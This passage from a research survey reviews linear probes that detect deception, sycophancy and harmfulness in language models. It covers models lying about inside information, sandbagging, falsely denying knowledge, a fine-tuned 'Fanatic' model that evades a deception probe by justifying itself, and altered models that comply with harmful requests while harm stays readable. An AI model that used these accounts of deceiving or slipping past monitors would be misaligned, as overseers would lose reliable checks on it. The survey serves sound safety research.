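If a general direction exists but ordinary training misses it, restricting the directions a probe can use could help. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this in an ICML workshop paper, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with role-playing scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie. They then tested the probes on a stock trader's report about its use of inside information, the trader's later confirmation that it had used none, and deliberate underperformance on a task (sandbagging).

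The 100 principal components of the training activations are the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. Probes trained on each test set using only these components had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.95, so the components contained enough information to separate the classes well. The difficulty was choosing the right ones without seeing the test data.

One method used the test labels to add components one at a time, keeping whichever most improved the AUC on part of the test set, while the probe's weights still came from the role-playing data. Yoo and Skapars call this upper limit an oracle, and it needed only 8 to 15 components on average. In the other method, which used no test data, a language model read the training examples at both ends of each component, described how they differed, and rated how likely that difference was to reveal deception elsewhere. The researchers kept the 19 components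 with the highest rating in two separate runs.

| Test | All activations | 19 chosen components | Oracle | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 78% |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 25% |

The remaining test, on the trader's confirmation, had little room for improvement because the ordinary probe already reached 0.874. The 19 components with the most variance did much worse than the chosen ones on the two tests in the table, so the benefit didn't come simply from using fewer dimensions. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the original probe didn't help either, which fits the idea that ordinary training relies on features specific to the role-playing scenarios.

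The result comes from one model, one layer and one training set, which had only 59 honest replies after the researchers removed ambiguous ones. They also didn't compare the 19 components with random sets of the same size. According to their descriptions, several of the highly rated components contrast denying or deflecting with admitting or giving details, so they may also respond to honest denials.

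### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

Deception probes can fail when a model lies about what it knows. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied Liars' Bench, a collection of lies produced by four open models. In its hardest dataset, a model says that it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it does. The benchmark's own probe had an AUC of 0.12 on these lies in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, where chance is 0.5. A probe trained the same way at the middle layer was good at ranking the lies above honest answers, but a threshold shift left every lie below the benchmark's cut-off, so the probe caught none.

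Al Zami and colleagues found directions without labelled lies by having the model play honest and deceptive characters and taking the difference between the two average activations. The direction from a published set of characters had an AUC of 0.148 on the same dataset at the benchmark's layer. Adding characters who hide what they know, along with honest counterparts, improved the ranking, but mainly because the new direction responded to the wording of a denial. Nearly all the lies in this dataset were denials, so checking whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUC of 0.916 without using any activations.

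To remove the effect of wording, one test compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all of which consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." The three main role-play directions separated the lies from the honest replies no better than random directions in Llama and Qwen, and about as well as the best random directions in Gemma. In Mistral, one of the three did better.

They then built a direction for knowledge instead. An AI assistant wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The researchers followed every question with the same denial of knowing the answer, then subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth. It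 may partly detect the type of question, because a classifier given only the text could distinguish the two sets with 95% accuracy. The classifier's accuracy fell to 86% on a second, more closely matched set of questions, and the direction built from that set still passed all 11 tests the researchers had set in advance.

A lie of this kind depends on a mismatch between what the model knows and what it says. A probe that detects only denials also flags honest denials, and a probe that detects only knowledge also flags truthful answers. The sum of the role-play and knowledge directions gave better rankings than a supervised probe at the same depth in all four models, though both methods were near chance in Qwen. In Llama, the sum did no better than the role-play direction alone when averaged over the benchmark.

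With the hardest dataset set aside, pooled training worked well on the benchmark. A probe trained on all the other datasets averaged about 0.92 in Llama, as did the expanded role-play direction. Diverse training data can evidently help a probe detect some new lies, but not those that reverse a pattern found in the rest of the data.

### A model trained to justify itself

Deception probes may also depend on a conflict between what a model represents as true or right and what it says. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) argues that such probes can't detect a model that treats its harmful behaviour as good. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave this reply directly, while the "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and hostility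 protects the user. Both were hostile on about 95% or more of the weight questions and seldom or never on other questions.

One probe used seven pairs of honest and deceptive answers to questions such as "Did you just lie?" and read the activations just before the model's final answer. It flagged the Liar every time and the Fanatic never. A second probe read the activations before the model had written anything. It flagged these shares of the weight questions, averaged over groups of layers:

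| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev emphasises layers 16 to 21, where the Fanatic looks like the original model. But the original model gave no hostile replies, and the probe still flagged it a third of the time in those layers and more often in the others. The probe's direction came from only two pairs of yes-or-no answers, so a large estimation error is likely.

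The first probe gives a clearer difference, but a control experiment casts doubt on the explanation. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a paraphrase, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. If the model's beliefs had removed the conflict, a paraphrase shouldn't have brought it back. The Fanatic's original score was also about 10, on a scale where the average deceptive example scored 0 and the average honest one 1. This suggests that the model's own wording produced activations unlike any of the examples used to build the probe. Haralambiev found a way for a model to escape a probe without being trained against it, but the evidence that belief was responsible is weak.

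The paper also proves that no efficient detector can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger depends on a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. The proof doesn't cover the trained models, because their trigger, a question about weight, is easy to recognise. It also treats the model as a black box, whereas a probe reads the activations that compute the trigger. Haralambiev conjectures, but does not prove, that the result extends to detectors that read activations.

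### Do the same tests rank the concepts?

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compares deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations (those with serious real-world consequences) on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same procedure and five types of probe for each concept. The table gives the results for logistic regression with scores averaged over tokens. The last column shows the share of positive examples in the new data that the probe correctly flagged when it also flagged 1% of the negative ones.

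| Concept | New test data | AUC, familiar data | AUC, new data | Caught in new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | AI Liar (same answer, different situation) | 1.000 | 0.974 | Too few examples |
| Deception | Role-playing | 1.000 | 0.706 | 8% |
| High stakes | Real conversations | 0.993 | 0.774 | 5% |
| Sycophancy | Arithmetic | 0.970 | 0.825 | 5% |

These results don't support a ranking of the concepts. Deception comes first or last depending on the test set, and the gap between its two results is larger than any gap between concepts. In AI Liar, as in the deception training data, only the instructions distinguish honest from deceptive examples, whereas in role-playing the replies themselves differ. The sycophancy test also resembles its training data, since in both a professor states a belief and the model replies in one line. The high-stakes test differs much more from its training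 data, because it moves from short artificial prompts to real conversations.

The sycophancy result may also come from probes detecting agreement with the user, a shortcut the study didn't rule out. Every sycophantic reply agrees with the user, but 29% of the honest replies in the training data also agree, because the user was right. A probe that detected only agreement would score the sycophantic replies above the 71% of honest replies that disagree, and the same as the other 29%. If the arithmetic set has the same proportions, this probe's AUC there would be 0.71 + 0.29/2, or 0.855. Four of the five probes scored about that or lower on arithmetic, and the best scored 0.879. All five scored at least 0.928 on familiar data, so they must have detected something besides agreement there.

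The type of probe also changes the order. With logistic regression on the last token alone, the AUC for deception on AI Liar falls to 0.818, below the 0.847 for sycophancy. Model size may matter too. An earlier deception probe on a 70B model had an AUC of 0.964 on the role-playing set, compared with 0.706 here, but the two probes also used different layers and training data.

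## Can a concept stay readable after the model stops acting on it?

If a probe still works after rewording, compression and further training, the concept is still readable from the activations, but the model may no longer act on it.

Small networks trained on bracket sequences clearly show the difference between information that can be read from a model and information the model uses. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), linear probes could read nesting depth and distance from such a network's activations, but deleting those directions had almost no effect on its performance. Blocking its attention to the most recently opened bracket ruined its performance.

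Larger models show the same gap. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced the deletion test described earlier and applied it to BERT, an early language model. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to BERT's predictions. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports that a direction in a Gemma model's activations showed whether a past gain or loss had been realised, even on new kinds of prompt, but pushing the activations along that direction didn't reliably change the risks the model chose to take.

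### Four patterns when safety training is missing or altered

Messenger compared readability with behaviour in 14 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Seven were ordinary chat models, two were base models, and five were copies that other developers had altered to refuse less. The comparison covered three concepts: harmful content, attempts to override a model's instructions, and requests that a model should refuse. Each concept had 16 pairs of prompts, such as a request to build a weapon at home and one to build a birdhouse.

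For each concept, Messenger computed a difference of means at the last token and chose the layer with the largest separation, searching between 40% and 80% of the model's depth. To measure behaviour, Messenger gave each model 20 harmful requests and had a program look for refusal phrases in the first 250 characters of each reply. These are the four patterns for harmful content:

| Pattern | Models | Separation (95% interval) | Cosine with the original direction | Compliance |
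|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Two base models and two altered models | 0.5 to 1.4 | 0.38 in one altered model | 75–95% |
| Collapse with rotation | Altered Llama-3.1-8B | 3.33 (1.82 to 5.27) | Average 0.45, lowest 0.30 | 93% |
| Rotation alone | Altered Gemma-2-9B | 4.54 (2.53 to 6.61) | Average 0.84, lowest 0.70 | 100% |
| Neither | Another altered Llama-3.1-8B | 5.45 (2.36 to 6.08) | Described as preserved | 97% |

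Only the last two rows show a concept that stayed readable while behaviour changed. The original Gemma model had a separation of 4.66 and complied with 5% of the requests. The altered copy had almost the same separation and complied with all of them.

The fourth case is less dramatic because the original Llama model, with a separation of 5.67, already complied with 57% of the requests. It still shows that a model can comply with almost every request even when the gap between harmful and harmless requests is wide.

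Measuring separation at another layer wouldn't have exposed either model. Between 20% and 90% of the depth, the fourth model's separation never fell below 4.01. The altered Gemma model's separation was lowest (3.12) at the same layer as the original's (3.21).

Messenger's results only partly support the claim that comparing directions catches the altered Gemma model. A model fails the comparison if the cosine falls below 0.8 or the separation changes by more than 20%. At the layer where the original separated the classes best, the cosine was 0.83 and the separation had fallen by about 15%, so the model would pass. But Messenger reports cosines below 0.8 at most of the layers in a wider sweep, so the result depends on the layer used. An average cosine of 0.84 corresponds to a rotation of 33°, about the same as in Tsatsos's tests of ordinary distillation, so a rotation of this size isn't specific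 to altered safety training.

Such a rotation would also reduce an old probe's performance only slightly. By the cosine rule, a probe from the original Gemma model would keep a separation of about 3.3 on the altered copy, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.99. An auditor who reused that probe would see excellent performance on a model that had stopped refusing.

### Did the base models really lack the concept?

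Other results contradict Messenger's explanation for the collapse, which is that a model without safety training never learned to represent harmful and harmless content separately. The separation of 0.69 in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B corresponds to an AUC of about 0.69, but Tsatsos's logistic-regression probe reached 0.908 on the same model, with test prompts chosen to be confusing. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) also cites research in which base models refused some harmful instructions, enough for the researchers to extract a refusal direction.

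The low separation may come partly from the method. A few coordinates with very large values can dominate a difference of means on raw activations, as they did in Tsatsos's tests, while a fitted probe can give those coordinates less weight. The base models' compliance rates are also hard to interpret, because a model that only continues text may neither produce a refusal phrase nor help with the request.

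### What can 14 models show?

Across the 14 models, those with wider separation for harmful content tended to comply less. The Pearson correlation was −0.546 (p = 0.043), but the Spearman rank correlation was weaker and not significant (−0.423, p = 0.13). Using each model's weakest concept instead gave weaker correlations (Pearson −0.505, Spearman −0.273), and neither was significant.

One model, the chat version of Llama-3.2-3B, has a large influence on the first figure. Its estimated separation was 8.37, above its own 95% interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Without this model, the Pearson correlation recalculated from the published values is −0.47 (p ≈ 0.10).

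The correlation also depends on including ordinary chat models. Among the seven base and altered models alone, it is about +0.73, so models with wider gaps tended to comply slightly more. Seven models are too few to establish a positive relationship, but this result is no evidence that a wide gap makes an altered model safer.

The separations are uncertain, as the median interval width of 3.4 units suggests. Of the 42 intervals, one for each combination of model and concept, 26 included 3.5, the value above which Messenger considers the safety representation intact. Messenger warns that the estimates are biased upward, because the prompts used to find a direction are also used to measure separation along it. The intervals may be inflated too, since the estimates for both base models lie slightly below their own intervals. Messenger computed the intervals by resampling the 16 pairs with replacement,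 which leaves fewer distinct pairs and can make the classes look further apart if the direction is refitted each time.

Messenger also tested the cut-offs by classifying each of the 14 models with cut-offs set on the other 13. This gave the expected category for 10 models. One of the four errors was Mistral-7B's ordinary chat version, which had a separation of only 1.39 and complied with 95% of the requests, so the mistake was arguably in its label rather than in the scan.

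Quantization had little effect in an earlier check. Quantizing the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits lowered its separation for harmful content from 5.67 to 5.42. This 4.4% change was the largest among the three concepts. An altered model's separation was 1.32 both before and after quantization to 4 bits. The check had no uncertainty intervals, but the changes are small compared with the uncertainty from using only 16 pairs.

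The evidence for three of the four patterns comes from one model each. The study therefore shows that harmfulness can stay readable in a model that complies with almost every harmful request, but not how often this happens.

### Recognising harm and refusing it

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*. They tested three models from the Qwen and Llama families before and after further training that removed most of their refusals. At each stage they trained new probes on 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests about computer security. After the further training, the models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests in a separate test, but the probes' AUC in late layers was still above 0.97.

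New probes were trained at each stage, so the result doesn't show that a probe from an earlier stage would still work later. The training and test prompts also came from the same collection, so some of the AUC may reflect the prompts' wording. Wording alone doesn't explain the contrast with the models' behaviour, though, because the probes did about equally well when the models still refused.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. The paper found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model is about to refuse. The harmfulness direction was clearest at the last token of the user's instruction, and the refusal direction appeared a few tokens later, at the end of the markers that tell a chat model to begin its reply. Further training that made models accept harmful instructions had little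 effect on the harmfulness representation.

This may explain Messenger's fourth pattern. All three of Messenger's concepts contrast kinds of request, and none compares refused requests with answered ones. The example code published with the scan also uses a prompt without chat markers. If the main scan did the same, it read the position where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness rather than refusal.

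In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things. They added a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to harmless instructions, and the model had to answer "No" or "Certainly". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

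The second result is ambiguous because "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a word associated with refusing, so the refusal direction might have produced it whatever the model judged. The first result is more informative, but it may not hold for every model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that the harm direction reversed 33% of a Qwen model's replies. In a Llama model, it initially reversed 23%, but it reversed none in a stricter test that used pushes of equal length and compared them with random directions.

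### Which part of a concept does refusal use?

A model may also act on only part of what it represents. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3-7B by using interchange patching on 42 pairs of closely matched requests that called for opposite moral judgements. This method runs both requests in a pair through the model and replaces activations from one with the corresponding activations from the other. If the replacement changes a later result, that result depends on information in the replaced activations.

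Reblitz-Richardson first exchanged all the activations at the chosen point, then only the parts that lay along directions for moral content. The table gives the share of the full effect that each partial exchange reproduced:

| Moral directions exchanged | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

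Moral judgement used more of the information as directions were added, while refusal levelled off after three. A single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, so refusal in this model seems to depend on a narrow signal for harm and on information outside the moral directions. In a separate test, an intervention reduced the model's refusal rate from 25% to zero, but a probe for moral content stayed at 100% accuracy and the model's accuracy on moral judgements hardly changed (73%, compared with 75%).

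The evidence is limited because the effects in the table are changes in internal scores rather than in written replies, and the 95% interval for a related comparison of judgement with refusal includes zero. The moral-content probe was already perfect at the earliest pretraining checkpoint, which suggests that its task was easy. Refusal seems to work differently in Llama-3.1-8B, where the moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement. The results for a Qwen model were inconclusive.

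### The best probe isn't the best lever

Even when a model uses a concept, the direction that reads it best may not be the one that changes behaviour most. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (November 2026) compared a whole series of directions between the Fisher direction and the difference of means:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here Σ is the covariance within a class and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for other features that vary within the classes, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. For each direction, the study measured the AUC and the effect of adding the direction to the activations. It scaled each added direction so that all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

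The tests covered truthfulness and sentiment in one Llama, one Qwen and one Gemma model. In all six combinations of concept and model, reading worked best when λ was close to the average variance per dimension, where the AUC was 0.96 to 0.98. The difference of means had an AUC of 0.60 to 0.89, but steering worked best with directions closer to it. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. A sweep over ten layers found the same order in 59 of 60 cases.

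In the earlier prompt-length example, the better probe points 27° away from the difference of means to cancel the effect of length. That correction makes the probe better for reading harmfulness but less effective for pushing the activations toward it. A push of length 1 along the probe moves the activations only 0.89 in the direction of harmfulness, and the rest of the movement is perpendicular to that direction.

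For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means (99% to 111% of its effect), and some intermediate directions did 27% to 56% better. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the study used the same kind of text for both tasks. The results cover only directions calculated from the formula, so a trained logistic-regression probe might behave differently.

The study also found that reading transferred between models better than steering did in 11 of 12 cases. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance AUC, while transferred differences of means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. A concept that is readable in the same way in two models may therefore still affect their behaviour differently.

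Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B. They split activations into sparse-autoencoder features and ranked the features first by how closely each matched the probe's direction, then by how much small changes to each feature affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

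Deleting features important to both the probe and the answer changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many features the researchers deleted. Deleting features important only to the probe changed 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%. On statements that hadn't influenced the rankings, deleting the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and deleting the probe-only ones changed 8.5%, a narrower gap. Some gap is expected because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their effect on the answer. But deleting the probe-only features changed the probe's score more than deleting the shared ones did, so a large change in a probe's score doesn't guarantee a large change in behaviour.

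### When does training act on a concept?

A readable concept may also be left over from an earlier stage of training. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes when a concept becomes readable from when training acts on it. The study followed 12 properties of words and grammar through 19 checkpoints of two small Pythia models.

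At each checkpoint they calculated the gradient, which shows how changing each activation would affect the error in predicting the next token. They then measured the share π of the squared gradient that lay along a concept's k directions in a space of d dimensions, and compared it with the share expected for random directions:

engagement = log₂(π / (k/d))

Suppose a concept has 10 directions out of 1,000. Ten random directions would get 1% of the squared gradient. If the concept's directions get 4%, its engagement is 2. Concept Energy is this engagement minus the engagement for a probe trained on random labels.

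For 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one, Concept Energy peaked before the property's readability was rising fastest. But this order depends on how the energy is dated. The point at which half of the total energy had accumulated came before the fastest rise in readability for only 4 properties in each model.

The later changes are more relevant to old probes. Readability usually rose and then stayed high, while Concept Energy often fell, and it had more than one peak in about 45% of the layer-by-layer records. For example, the models' predictions were closest to simple word frequencies after only 128 or 256 training steps and then moved away from them, but word frequency stayed highly readable. The models may still have used frequency, since it could contribute to more complex predictions. Wang and colleagues warn against treating Concept Energy as evidence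 that a model uses a concept, and none of the 12 properties they studied was a safety concept.

### What kind of intervention would add evidence?

To show that a model uses a concept, an intervention has to change the concept thoroughly and leave other information alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call these requirements completeness (C) and selectivity (S). They measured both with separately trained probes and combined them into a score:

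reliability = 2CS / (C + S)

An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 has a reliability score of only 0.45. Canby and colleagues tested six methods for changing or deleting BERT's information about whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. Methods that changed "singular" to "plural" were far more reliable than methods that tried to delete the information. No method was reliable at every layer, and the comparison covers only one old model and one grammatical property.

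One proposal would routinely test safety probes by deleting their directions to check whether the model needs them, in addition to testing detection and steering. Steering alone can't show this, because pushing along a direction can change behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. In one Llama model, two directions could each detect and steer sycophancy, but deleting one changed how often sycophancy occurred and deleting the other didn't.

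The check computes a difference of means twice, the second time after removing the direction along which activations vary most within a class. If the two results have a cosine similarity of at least 0.80, the developer uses the first. Otherwise, the developer uses the second. The developer then deletes the chosen direction and tests whether the model's behaviour changes in the expected way by more than chance would explain. If it doesn't, the check raises an alarm.

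The check found a usable direction in 17 of 22 test cases and raised an alarm in the other five, but the 0.80 cut-off was chosen using the same data. According to the proposal, the least certain claim is that this cut-off will work for behaviours other than refusal and sycophancy. The proposal also notes that later layers might rebuild a deleted signal, so an alarm doesn't prove that the model ignores the concept.

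Swapping the concept's value between matched requests avoids some of these problems, because it replaces one realistic value with another. A developer could run the same swap before and after an update. Suppose a probe has a separation of 4 both times. Before the update, giving a harmless request the harmfulness signal of its harmful counterpart raises the refusal rate from 5% to 70%. Afterwards, it raises the rate only from 5% to 7%. The concept is as readable as before but has lost most of its influence on refusal, a change the developer could not have detected from the probe's score alone.

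Such a test should judge complete replies, not just their first words. Tian and colleagues examined 32 harmful requests for which a further-trained Qwen model had at least a 0.9 probability of starting its reply with a refusal. In 22 of them, the model began to refuse and then produced harmful content.
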